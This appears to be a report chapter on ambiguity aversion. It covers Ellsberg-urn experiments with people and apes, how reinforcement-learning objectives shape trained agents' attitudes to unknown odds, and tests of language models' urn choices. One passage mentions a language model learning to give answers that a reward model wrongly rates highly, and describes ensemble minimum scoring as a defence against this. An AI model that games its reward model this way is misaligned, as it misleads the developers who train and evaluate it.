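People may avoid an unknown urn because the known one beside it reminds them of how little they know. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed this in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995). When people priced both of Ellsberg's bets, they offered much more for the one with known odds. When separate groups each priced only one bet, most of the difference disappeared. Fox and Tversky extended the idea beyond urns, for example to bets on the temperature in a familiar city and an unfamiliar one with a similar climate.

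Almost every experiment in this section shows people both a bet with known probabilities and a bet with unknown ones. If Fox and Tversky are right, the results overstate how much ambiguity matters to someone who faces an uncertain situation without a better-known one to compare it to.

Whether this cause applies to a trained agent depends on how the agent evaluates its options. If it values each one without information about the others, a known urn can't make an unknown urn look worse. If it processes all the options together, as a language model does when it reads a list of choices, the contrast could affect its answer. A tester can check by offering the bets in separate runs and clearing the agent's memory between them, which isn't possible with people.

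### Suspicion about who filled the urn

Subjects may also think that the experimenter has rigged the urn to save money. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, tested this by varying who filled the urn and what that person stood to gain. The urn held 10 red balls and 20 that were black or yellow. The 104 bettors chose between red and black, then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Someone who picks red and then "black or yellow" has chosen known odds both times.

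In one version, another participant filled the urn and lost whatever the bettor won, and 48.5 percent of bettors chose known odds both times. When the person filling the urn earned the same amount as the bettor, only 22.6 percent did. When the experimenter filled it in the usual way, 57.5 percent did, which isn't significantly different from the first version. Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people treat the standard experiment as a game against the experimenter.

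When an opponent fills the urn, choosing known odds makes sense even without ambiguity aversion, because an opponent who expected a bet on black could leave out the black balls. The two bets with known odds have chances of one third and two thirds, so together they average one win whatever the opponent does.

The friendly version removed suspicion, but it also gave bettors a reason to guess a color, because the person filling the urn could help them by using only black or only yellow balls. This probably explains some of the drop from 57.5 to 22.6 percent.

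Other experiments removed the opponent without adding a partner. Oechssler and Roomets had students hammer nails into a board before they knew what it was for. Rubber balls then fell past the nails, and where they landed determined how many marbles of each color went into the urn, so not even the experimenters could predict the mix. The share of ambiguity-averse students was about the same as in a control group that could suspect the experimenter of rigging the urn. Li and colleagues compared urns whose contents were determined by the experimenter, another student, random numbers or the decimals of city temperatures. The average matching probability for two colors was between 0.46 and 0.49 in all four groups, and the overall measures of ambiguity aversion did not differ significantly.

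*Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) reports a very different result. In 16 sessions with 418 people in total, each person sent the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. The choice of symbol didn't affect the sender's own payoff. People could then bet on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others had sent. Bets on symbols were more popular in 14 of the sessions. They were also more popular in later sessions that rewarded people for choosing the bet they really preferred. In those sessions, the winning symbol was drawn from a virtual urn containing the symbols the others had sent.

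This reversal doesn't show that people like ambiguity. In the original 16 sessions, people who had sent a symbol were about 48 percentage points more likely to bet on it, which suggests that they expected others to think as they did. If so, they thought their odds were better than even. Chen accepts that this belief could have outweighed slight ambiguity aversion, or that people may have been neutral toward ambiguity.

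The experiments suggest that suspicion can make people avoid unknown odds but is probably not the only cause. It would also carry over to a trained agent more easily than the other human causes. An agent whose training included many rigged games might keep avoiding unknown odds even when nobody is working against it. Good evidence that nobody with a stake in the result had touched the urn should make a suspicious agent willing to bet on it, but would make no difference to an agent that dislikes ambiguity itself.

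### Dislike of ambiguity itself

Some people avoid ambiguity even when it can only help them. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2023) offered 708 Americans a bet that pays $3 if two balls drawn with replacement from the same urn have the same color. With 50 red and 50 blue balls, the chance of winning is one half. With any other mix it is higher, because one color is more common and so more likely to come up twice. If the share of red balls is either 0.3 or 0.7, as in the unknown urn of the standard bet, the chance is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58.

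A maxmin agent and a smooth agent would both prefer the unknown urn here, since it has no bad case. Yet 44.6 percent of people valued the two-ball bet more with the known urn than with the unknown one, and 54.9 percent preferred a one-ball bet with a known even chance to the two-ball bet with the unknown urn. The average values were 118 cents for the one-ball bet, 110 for two balls from the known urn and 101 for two balls from the unknown urn. About half of the 17-cent gap between the highest and lowest values therefore comes from having two draws, not from ambiguity.

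Most people seem to have understood that an uneven urn is better for the two-ball bet. A group of 179 people valued the bet at an average of 99 cents if the urn held between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100, 132 cents for 60 to 100, and 208 cents for 95 to 100, and 147 of them put the three bets in the right order. Jabarian and Lazarus couldn't rule out that some people imagined someone refilling the urn at random between draws, but even then the chance of winning would be at least one half. The preference was also closely correlated with a dislike of lotteries whose odds are themselves chosen at random, so people may have been avoiding complexity.

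Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, found a similar mistake in an experiment with 27 people. They used the one-choice version of Ellsberg's test. The known urn gave a 49 percent chance of drawing white, and the unknown urn held green and yellow balls. Before seeing two balls drawn from the unknown urn, with replacement, people had to decide how they would bet after each possible result. The most common plan was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each.

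After drawing one ball of each color, a person would do better to bet on whichever color came first than to bet on white, whatever the urn contains. Green is equally likely to have come first or second, so this plan wins half the time, while betting on white wins 49 percent of the time. Two thirds of the subjects chose plans that were worse than some alternative whatever the urn contained. Maxmin and the smooth model both rule out such choices. Most of those who bet on white after a mixed result said they would have done the same without seeing any draws, so the same habit may explain many ordinary Ellsberg choices.

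One of the formal models allows the preference in the two-ball experiment. If a multiplier agent's imagined opponent can change the draws themselves, and θ is 50, the agent values the two-ball version of the standard bet at about 35 and a bet with a known even chance at 50. This kind of distrust doesn't fade as evidence comes in, but we can't tell from the experiment whether people have it or just dislike complicated bets.

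A direct dislike of ambiguity is less likely than suspicion to carry over to an agent that learns only from reward. In the two-ball version of the standard bet, the known urn wins 50 times in 100 and the unknown urn wins 58, so rewarding wins would teach the agent to pick the unknown urn. A language model could still learn to avoid ambiguity from human writing. Complexity could also affect an agent if working out the better bet takes more computation than it has.

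### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Alexandra Rosati and Brian Hare tested other apes for ambiguity aversion in *Chimpanzees and bonobos distinguish between risk and ambiguity* (2011). The animals chose between an option that always gave them a food they liked moderately and one that might give them a food they liked more. In some trials they had information about the chance of getting the better food, and in others they had none. Both species chose the uncertain option less often when they had no information about the chance.

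This result in apes makes it less likely that ambiguity aversion depends on language or on ideas about how researchers spend their budgets. But the better food could only come from the uncertain option, so the experiment had no equivalent of Ellsberg's swap of the winning color. Apes that made a single, pessimistic guess about the unknown chances would have chosen the same way.

The apes are also weak evidence about how widely the trait arises, because they and humans may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Still, a rule of avoiding the unfamiliar can keep an animal from eating something poisonous. A trained agent could learn a similar rule if unfamiliar options usually turned out badly in its training tasks.

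## What training does to an agent's attitude to ambiguity

An agent that learns only from reward does not inherit human habits, so its attitude to ambiguity has to come from what the training procedure maximizes and the situations the agent trains in. The usual procedures maximize average reward, which favors ambiguity neutrality in situations like those seen in training. Other procedures can favor aversion, and some designers build it in on purpose.

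### Why average reward favors neutrality

Suppose an agent with a memory plays many short games. At the start of each game, the training program secretly draws an environment θ, such as an urn with a certain share of red balls, from a distribution P(θ). *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) explains why this training leads toward a Bayes-optimal agent, one that gets the highest average reward possible given P(θ) and what it has observed.

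Write J(π, θ) for the average reward of a policy π in environment θ. Training searches for the policy with the highest value of

Σ_θ P(θ) J(π, θ).

Each J is itself an average over the histories τ that could unfold in that environment, weighted by their probabilities. If R(τ) is the total reward in a history, we can rearrange the sum as

Σ_τ [ Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | π, θ) ] R(τ).

The bracketed term is the overall probability of a history for someone who knows how often each environment comes up but not which one they are in. The hidden environments affect the score only through this probability. The best policy therefore maximizes expected reward under a single prior, the training distribution, as Savage's theory requires.

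Suppose that, in the standard bet, half of the training games use an unknown urn with a 0.3 chance of red and half use one with a 0.7 chance. The unknown urn then pays 50 on average, the same as the known urn. If the known urn's chance of red falls to 0.46, an agent that still picks it earns 4 less per game on average than one that switches to the unknown urn, so reward favors switching.

The same reasoning applies to learning within a game. Across the training games in which seven of the first ten draws are red, a further bet on red pays 68.7 on average, which is the value an ambiguity-neutral agent gave it earlier. If a network learns to predict its reward from what it remembers, its prediction will approach this figure, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

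### How close trained networks come

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the theory on 14 simple tasks for which the best possible behavior can be calculated. In ten of them, a network predicted the next item in a random sequence. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each run of a task lasted 20 steps and had new hidden settings.

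After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Networks that started from different random settings also converged on the same behavior. Mikulik and colleagues then compared the networks' memories with the statistics that a Bayes-optimal agent keeps, such as the number of wins on each machine. The Bayes-optimal agent's states were enough to reproduce the networks' behavior. The networks' states reproduced the Bayes-optimal agent's behavior less accurately, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant details, such as the order of the results.

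These findings depend on whether the network can represent the best policy and whether training reaches it. Mikulik and colleagues warn that either condition may fail in more complex tasks. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) predicts that sequence models will do worst near the start of a sequence, when it is least clear which hidden source is producing it. If so, trained agents would be furthest from optimal when ambiguity is greatest.

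In the puzzle games in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, training moves small language models toward the best policy without reaching it. In one condition, the usual tool has stopped working in 5 percent of games, and the best policy is to try it once more after a first failure and switch tools after a second. An ideal agent would put the probability that the tool has stopped working at 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. Models that had only imitated a Bayesian player switched 22 and 56 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, they switched 10 and 77 percent of the time.

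When early switches made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer in the imitated games, however, none of 90 runs learned to switch early, and reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it. An agent that starts out almost never choosing unfamiliar options could therefore keep this habit through a short period of training, even if those options give more reward.

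### Unfamiliar situations

The neutrality result is also limited to environments that can come up in training, and more training wouldn't remove this limit. Training maximizes a sum over only those environments, so two policies that act alike in all of them get the same score, however differently they would act elsewhere. An agent trained only on urns of red and black balls will respond in some way to an urn with yellow balls, but training never rewarded one response to that urn over another. Ortega and colleagues' analysis likewise assumes that the true environment is among those the agent trained on.

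This is a serious limit because training, as in the puzzle games, turns most of the ambiguity in familiar situations into something close to ordinary risk. The ambiguity that matters for the argument about control arises mostly in new situations, where average reward in training doesn't determine the agent's attitude to ambiguity at all.

### Training that averages a function of success

Developers don't always maximize plain average reward. Suppose that they instead maximize

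Σ_θ P(θ) φ( J(π, θ) ),

where φ is some increasing function of how well the policy does in each hidden environment. If φ is a straight line, the best policy is ambiguity neutral, as before. If φ is concave, the sum is the smooth ambiguity model, with the training distribution as the agent's belief about which model is true. If training counts only the environment in which the policy does worst, the result is maxmin. For tasks with many steps, the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives a version of the smooth model that treats ambiguity about the next state separately at each step.

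The rule requires the training program to average the agent's results *within* each hidden environment before it applies φ, so the program must score several attempts in the same environment together. If it instead applied a square root to each payoff, it would favor risk aversion but not ambiguity aversion.

Developers do something similar when they train language models on problems with right or wrong answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program marks them. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms differ mainly in the function that they apply to the success rate *p* on each problem before averaging over problems:

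- REINFORCE, the simplest, uses *p* itself.
- Training only on the correct attempts uses a function close to log *p*.
- GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, uses a function close to the arcsine of √*p*.

These functions come from how each algorithm weights its updates. GRPO divides the rewards for a problem by their standard deviation, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a right-or-wrong answer. One divided by this quantity is the slope of 2 arcsin √*p*, so GRPO in effect maximizes that function. Averaging over only the correct attempts divides by *p*, and 1/*p* is the slope of the logarithm.

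Davis and Recht don't discuss ambiguity, but we can apply their functions to the standard bet. Suppose the agent makes many attempts with the same unknown urn and doesn't learn between attempts which urn it is. The average of log 0.3 and log 0.7 is log 0.458, so an agent trained with the logarithm should value the unknown urn at about 45.8. The arcsines of √0.3 and √0.7 average to the arcsine of √0.5, so the GRPO function gives exactly 50. The table adds two other pairs of possible chances and two other objectives. All the figures are calculations, not measurements of trained models.

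| What training averages | Chance is 0.3 or 0.7 | Chance is 0.1 or 0.3 | Chance is 0.7 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Arcsine of its square root | 50 | 19.0 | 81.0 |
| Logarithm | 45.8 | 17.3 | 79.4 |
| Chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds | 35.8 | 16.2 | 72.5 |
| Worst case | 30 | 10 | 70 |

The GRPO function makes the agent slightly averse to ambiguity when success is unlikely and slightly fond of it when success is likely, the opposite of the usual human pattern for gains. The two effects cancel across a bet on red and a bet against red. For example, if the chance of red is either 0.1 or 0.3, the agent values the bet on red at 19.0 and the bet against red at 81.0. Its matching probabilities for the two bets add up to 1, so it would count as ambiguity neutral on a test that uses their sum.

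The fourth row of the table represents an objective that rewards a model if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this is linear in *p* when *k* is 1 and concave when *k* is 2 or more. The unknown urn in the standard bet is worth 50 when *k* is 1, 46.1 when *k* is 2 and 35.8 when *k* is 8. As *k* grows, the value approaches the maxmin value of 30.

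Another method, from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deliberately approximates the logarithm with a series. In the basic version, the number of terms equals the number of attempts at each problem. By our calculation, the unknown urn would be worth 48.7 with two attempts, 47.1 with four and 46.1 with eight. The method is meant to learn more from hard problems, and any ambiguity aversion would be a side effect. *RL2ML* (2026) studies a wider family of objectives, some of which emphasize hard problems even more than the logarithm does. For example, if the weight on each problem were 1/*p*² instead of 1/*p*, the unknown urn would be worth 42.

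An agent would acquire these attitudes only if several conditions hold. One is that the attempts the program scores together share a hidden environment. If the program picks a new urn for every attempt, the agent's success rate on the problem is 0.5, and all of these functions give the bet a value of 50.

Doing well in one environment must also conflict with doing well in another. Davis and Recht note that a sufficiently flexible model could in principle answer every question correctly, in which case the choice of function wouldn't affect the final policy. No policy can win every draw from an urn, so the function matters there. It may also matter in more practical training. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses a model of how language models train on right-or-wrong problems to prove that, once a language model's strategies specialize in different problems, any update that raises average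 success lowers success on some problem.

Finally, the agent's own randomness can remove the reason for aversion. If the agent can choose a color, betting on red half the time gives it a success rate of 0.5 with either version of the unknown urn. Even if red is always the winning color, an agent trained with the logarithm has a reason to choose randomly between the urns. When the known chance is 0.46, the best policy is to choose the unknown urn about 48 percent of the time. To a tester, this would look like indifference between the urns rather than a sharp change of preference at 0.458.

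These objectives could plausibly produce mild ambiguity aversion in some language models. It is less clear whether a model trained this way on mathematics problems would apply the same attitude to a bet, a business decision or anything else it wasn't trained on.

### Teaching agents to avoid or seek the unfamiliar

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) set out in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* to train agents that respond to ambiguity. To let an agent detect that it was in an unfamiliar situation, they used the fact that networks with equally good training scores can disagree about new inputs.

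They first trained an ensemble of 20 networks separately on the same choices between two urns of ten marbles. Green marbles were worth 1, white marbles 0 and red marbles -1. All the marbles in the left urn were the same color, while the right urn held a random mix. The networks were given the contents of both urns and learned to estimate the value of choosing each urn.

Grau-Moya and colleagues then kept the ensemble fixed and trained a second policy to make the choice. For each urn, this policy received only the average of the 20 estimates and their standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagreed. It couldn't see the urns themselves. Its training games included blue marbles, which the ensemble had never seen. Depending on the version of the experiment, a blue marble gave a reward of −1, 0, 1 or 2.

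The final test replaced the blue marbles with yellow ones, which neither the ensemble nor the second policy had seen before. The left urn now always held ten white marbles, so it was certain to give no reward. For each version, the researchers tested five agents on all 66 possible mixes in the right urn and showed each mix in 100 different orders, which gave 33,000 choices.

The networks in the ensemble disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles rose. Agents that had received a reward of −1 for blue marbles chose the safe urn more often when the other urn held more yellow marbles. Agents that had received a reward of 1 or 2 for blue marbles chose the urn with yellow marbles more often instead. The pattern was similar in a version where the agents couldn't see the urns' contents and had to learn about them over 20 draws. In that version, every agent drew from the left urn first, where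 a single draw revealed the color of all ten marbles.

The last experiment took place in a simulated room with 20 marbles on the floor. The agent could see two tiles in each direction and had 80 steps to collect marbles. The ensemble had seen only green and red marbles, while the second policy had also seen blue ones, which always gave some agents a reward of 1 and others a reward of −1. The test added gray marbles, which were new to both. Over 200 random layouts, agents rewarded for blue marbles collected more gray ones than agents penalized for them. The penalized agents also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because avoiding both red and gray ones made the green ones harder to reach.

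These experiments show that an agent's response to unfamiliar options can depend on whether earlier ones turned out well or badly. They therefore give no reason to expect all trained agents to tend toward caution. An agent whose unfamiliar options usually turned out well in training could learn to seek them out.

The agents also had help that most trained agents lack. The researchers built a separate detector for unfamiliar situations and withheld other information from the policy that used it. They warn that a second policy with direct access to the situation might learn to ignore the detector and would then have no reliable response to a truly new situation.

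### Ambiguity aversion or a low opinion of novelty

The cautious agents behaved as if they were ambiguity averse, but a single pessimistic belief would explain the same choices. Training maximized the second policy's average reward, so the neutrality result applies to it too. During its training, strong disagreement in the ensemble was a sign of blue marbles. If blue marbles always gave a reward of −1, then −1 is the best estimate of the reward for any marble that makes the ensemble disagree.

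An urn holds four green marbles, two red and four yellow. If each yellow marble is worth −1, a draw from the urn is worth −0.2 on average, which is less than the 0 from the white urn. If each yellow marble is worth 1, the average is 0.6. An ambiguity-neutral agent would avoid the urn if it believed yellow marbles were worth −1 and choose it if it believed they were worth 1.

Swapping the winning color would distinguish such a belief from ambiguity aversion, but the main experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues don't include this test. The test could offer the agent two contracts on the same urn, one that pays the value of the marble it draws and one that pays the negative of that value. An agent that believes yellow marbles are worth −1 should refuse the first contract on the urn above and accept the second, from which it expects to receive 0.2. A maxmin agent that thinks a yellow marble could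 be worth anything from −1 to 1 should refuse both.

Refusing both contracts would still not prove that an agent is averse to ambiguity, since an agent trained on rigged games might simply expect this one to be rigged too. To rule this out, the tester would have to train the agent on games in which unfamiliar marbles helped each side of a bet equally often.

Either kind of agent would have a reason to keep its surroundings familiar. But an agent that merely expects novelty to turn out badly should become less cautious with further training in which novelty leads to high reward, and it would welcome a novel situation if it could bet on a bad outcome.

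Grau-Moya and colleagues produced risk aversion by a different method. During training, the environment multiplied the probability of each outcome by *e*^(β*V*), where *V* is the agent's own estimate of that outcome's value. With β = −1, an urn with equal numbers of green and red marbles would produce green only about 12 percent of the time. The imagined opponent of a multiplier agent changes the odds in the same way. The trained agents avoided variable payoffs even when they knew exactly what the urn contained. This agrees with Strzalecki's result that a multiplier agent whose opponent can change every draw looks risk averse.

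### Planning for the worst case

Designers can also build caution into an agent's objective, partly because the simulator in which an agent trains never matches the world exactly. In a robust decision process, the designer specifies a set of transition models, each giving the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst model in the set. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that average over the set, which would be ambiguity neutral. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences and an engineering method for robust planning led independently to the same calculation.

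The size of the set determines how cautious the agent is. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses all models within a certain relative entropy of the training environment. If the agent's best guess for the chance of red is 0.5, a limit of 0.082 allows any chance between 0.3 and 0.7, so the agent values the bet on red at 30. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) instead builds the set from mixtures of given models, such as different simulators.

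As with multiplier preferences, this produces ambiguity aversion only if the limit is smaller for chances the agent knows well. If the limit were the same for every action, the agent would value the known urn at 30 too.

Many robust methods also let the worst case differ for each state and action, partly because this makes the calculation easier. Suppose an agent makes two bets that each pay 100 if they win, one on red in a draw from the unknown urn and one on black in another draw. Together, the bets pay 100 on average whether the chance of red is 0.3 or 0.7. But an agent that assumes the worst separately for each bet values them at 30 + 30 = 60, so it would pay to avoid ambiguity that the two bets cancel out. A maxmin agent that recognizes that both draws come from the same urn would value the bets at 100 and have no reason to pay.

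*Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose caution does depend on the situation. Its objective, free energy, combines the expected cost of its actions with a measure of how far its behavior departs from a reference model, which may simply encode the goal. The agent minimizes the highest free energy that any environment in its ambiguity set could produce. The size of that set can vary with the state and action.

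The resulting policy chooses actions at random, and the probability of each action falls exponentially as its "cost of ambiguity" rises. Given two actions that are otherwise equal, the agent chooses the one whose cost of ambiguity is higher by 1 about 27 percent of the time. Shafiei and colleagues tested the method on real rovers that had to reach a destination while avoiding obstacles, using a model learned from biased data. Their agent completed the task in settings where a leading free-energy method without protection against ambiguity failed.

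This agent is ambiguity averse in a fairly strong sense, because it avoids actions whose effects it can't predict well. But the designers supplied the worst-case rule and the size of each ambiguity set, so the rovers aren't evidence that ordinary training would produce this attitude. They do show that it can be useful when a model is wrong, which gives developers a reason to build it in.

Some AI safety researchers pursue similar designs under the name infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that judges policies by their worst case over a set of hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better than ordinary reinforcement learning agents by that standard.

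Built-in caution could also prevent an agent from resolving ambiguity through learning. In *Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025), a controller that plans for the worst case explores less as the range of possible models widens. Exploring less gives it less data to narrow that range. In *Robust Exploratory Stopping under Ambiguity in Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Wong and Park (2025) justify robust methods by noting that ambiguity may remain even after extensive learning.

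### Pessimism about options with little data

Designers also use caution when a reinforcement learning agent has to learn from a fixed set of records and can't try actions for itself. This caution, called pessimism, means lowering the estimated value of actions about which there is little data. Without it, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick one that did well in the records by chance.

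Suppose one action won 3 times in 4 attempts and another won 280 times in 400. With a prize of 100, their estimated values are 75 and 70. A simple form of pessimism subtracts one standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off. This reduces the values to 53.3 and 67.7, so the agent prefers the action with more data.

An ambiguity-neutral agent could make the same choice. If it initially considers every winning chance from 0 to 1 equally likely, it uses Bayes' rule to value the actions at 66.7 and 69.9, and also prefers the second. The two agents differ when they bet on an action *failing*. The Bayesian agent values these bets at 33.3 and 30.1, so it prefers the action with less data. The pessimistic agent values them at 3.3 and 27.7, so it still prefers the action with more data. Its pessimism is therefore ambiguity aversion and not just a sensible correction for luck.

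Similar methods can protect the training of language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to score well on it. The language model may learn to give answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly. To reduce this risk, developers can train several reward models and use the lowest score. Suppose three reward models score one answer 9, 8 and 4, and a second answer 6, 6 and 6. This method favours the second answer because its lowest score is higher, even though its average is lower.

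This is a maxmin rule for ambiguity about what people want. It affects which answers the language model learns to give, but the ensemble isn't part of the finished model. The model could learn to avoid controversial or unusual answers without becoming generally averse to unknown probabilities. Pessimism can have other effects if the finished agent still uses it to make decisions, such as leading the agent to defer to a human mentor.

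### Optimism as a way to explore

An agent that can try things for itself has good reasons to favor the unknown. Suppose an ambiguity-neutral agent makes two bets on red and can choose either urn each time. Choosing the known urn twice pays 100 on average. If the agent starts with the unknown urn, the first bet is still worth 50. After a red ball, another bet on that urn is worth 58, and after a black ball the agent can switch to the known urn for 50. The expected total is 50 + 0.5 × 58 + 0.5 × 50 = 104.

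Repeated games reward an agent for trying the unknown urn first, even if the initial chances of winning from it are slightly worse, because the agent can use what it learns in later rounds. An agent trained mainly on such games might do the same in a single bet, where the information has no use, and so look ambiguity seeking.

Some designers encourage exploration directly by having the agent value each option by the best outcome its data allow. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, built a planner that follows the weighted rule and lets the user choose α, here the weight on the best case. In one of their examples, an action has two possible outcomes, and the probability of the first is between 0.1 and 0.7. If the first outcome is worth 100 and the second is worth nothing, the action is worth 10 when α is 0, 40 when α is 0.5 and 70 when α is 1.

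Beard and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated sailing task, where changing winds made the results of each move hard to predict. Purely robust planning could fail because it avoided the uncertain moves needed to reach the goal, and a more optimistic setting did better. A developer who wants an agent to perform well in unpredictable environments may therefore make it less averse to ambiguity.

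Their planner also treats ambiguity differently when it simulates and when it acts. While simulating possible futures, it explores the action with the best optimistic value, whatever α is, but it applies the user's α when it chooses what to do. With α at 0, the agent is ambiguity seeking in its simulations but ambiguity averse in its actions, so records of its simulations would be a poor guide to how it acts.

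## How language models choose between known and unknown probabilities

When researchers put Ellsberg's question to language models in words, most of the models picked the known urn almost every time, whereas only about half of people show ambiguity aversion. This is the most direct evidence that trained agents are ambiguity averse. But a model that rated the urns equally and named the known one by default would give the same answers.

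### A choice between two urns

*Sparks of Rationality* tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. Some were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In each trial, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing red from either urn won the same prize, such as $30. The model had to name one urn and couldn't say it was indifferent. The researchers varied the prize and listed the urns in random order.

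Most models chose the known urn close to 100 percent of the time. The exception was the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, which mostly chose based on the order of the options. This made it look neutral, but its choices are not evidence of any attitude to ambiguity.

The smallest Qwen3 model behaved very differently when the prompt stated all the odds. It chose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a chance of winning between 0.30 and 0.70. With thinking turned on, it took the gamble when the average payoff was higher than the sure amount and refused it when the average was lower, switching sharply between the two. It therefore seems nearly risk neutral but strongly ambiguity averse.

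But the two tests also differ in how often the options had equal average payoffs. The gambles with stated odds had essentially no ties, because their average payoff was always about 5 to 15 percent above or below the sure amount. In the urn test, every choice was a tie for a model that considered red and black equally likely. A model that always chooses by average payoff, and picks the known urn when the averages are equal, would produce both results.

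The method used to generate answers could also have exaggerated a slight preference for known probabilities. The models always produced the most probable token instead of sampling at random, so a model with a 57 percent chance of answering "known" would give that answer every time. The near-perfect rates therefore don't show that the models are more averse to ambiguity than people are.

*Sparks of Rationality* also tested whether sadness changes the models' choices, because sadness seems to make people less ambiguity averse. Telling Qwen3-4B to act sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often. Adding a pattern associated with sad text to the model's internal activity made it choose the known urn less often, especially for large prizes. This second result could mean that the model became less averse to ambiguity, or that it chose more randomly, which would also move it toward picking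 each urn half the time. Random choice is a possible explanation because the same technique made the model less sensitive to average payoffs when applied too strongly.

### Betting on red, then on black

Black never won in those trials, so a model that simply gave red a lower probability in the unknown urn would also have chosen the known one. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked about both colors in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, with a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the results are best read as evidence about older ones.

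The prompt described an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 balls in an unknown mix. The model chose an urn for a bet that paid $20 if the ball drawn was red, then chose again for a bet that paid $20 if it was black. It also gave a brief explanation and a confidence level. The researchers repeated this 100 times with each model.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, the four large models of the newer generation, chose the known urn for both colors in all 100 runs. The runs used random sampling, at a setting where a model with a 57 percent leaning toward one answer would have chosen it only about 64 percent of the time, so the four models must have leaned strongly toward the known urn. They could still have had no preference between the bets, since a model may break ties the same way every time. Running one model 100 times is also more like asking one person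 the same question 100 times than like asking 100 people.

The question was one of six about preferences, with others covering matters such as loss aversion and impatience. Across all six, the newer large models gave the typical human answer about 27 percentage points more often than the older models. They gave answers that fit expected utility theory about 33 points less often than smaller models of the same generation. They also gave the typical human answer more often than those smaller models, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. On ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, newer and larger models were more rational. Since the preference results combine six questions, they don't show that ambiguity aversion in particular grew with size.

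### Preference or tie-breaking

Bini and colleagues count choosing the known urn twice as irrational, because no single prior makes the known urn strictly better for both colors. But an ambiguity-neutral model that gives each color a 0.5 chance values all four bets at $10, so it can choose the known urn both times without violating expected utility theory. The contradiction in Ellsberg's argument requires strict preferences, and a forced choice can't show whether the model has them.

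There is good evidence that language models break ties toward the safer option. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount and at most 10 percent of the time when it was lower. When the two were equal, eight of the nine models took the gamble on only 11 to 38 percent of trials. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which took about half the gambles even when they were worse than the sure amount.

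These models knew all the odds, so ambiguity aversion can't explain their choices. The five that followed average payoffs closely seem to lean toward certainty too weakly for it to matter much unless the options are equally good. If such a model treats "known" like "certain", it will pick the known urn in Ellsberg's question but give up almost nothing for it. The argument about control depends on how much an agent would give up to remove ambiguity, so a preference that only breaks ties gives it very little support.

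The order of the options is another possible explanation for these results. Bini and colleagues' prompt listed the known urn first for both red and black, so a model that picks the first option whenever it is indifferent would look perfectly ambiguity averse. However, when the four large models were offered an even chance of $1,000 or a sure $500, which have the same average payoff, they chose the sure $500 in every run, although it was listed second. This makes option order a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model that prefers certainty wouldn't be indifferent between those two options.

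### Lowering the known chance

A better test would make the known urn slightly worse. In the standard bet, an ambiguity-neutral agent values both urns at 50, so it may choose the known urn just to break the tie. If a tester lowered the known urn's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.45, and then to 0.35, a model that was only breaking a tie would switch to the unknown urn at the first reduction. An ambiguity-averse model would stay with the known urn until the expected loss became too large.

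The table shows which urn different agents would choose at each known chance. It includes 0.49 because mild aversion can disappear by 0.45.

| Agent | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity neutral, breaks ties toward the known urn | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Smooth, square-root φ | Known | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weight of 0.75 on the worst case | Known | Known | Known | Unknown |
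| Maxmin | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Single belief that red has a chance of 0.4, red wins | Known | Known | Known | Unknown |
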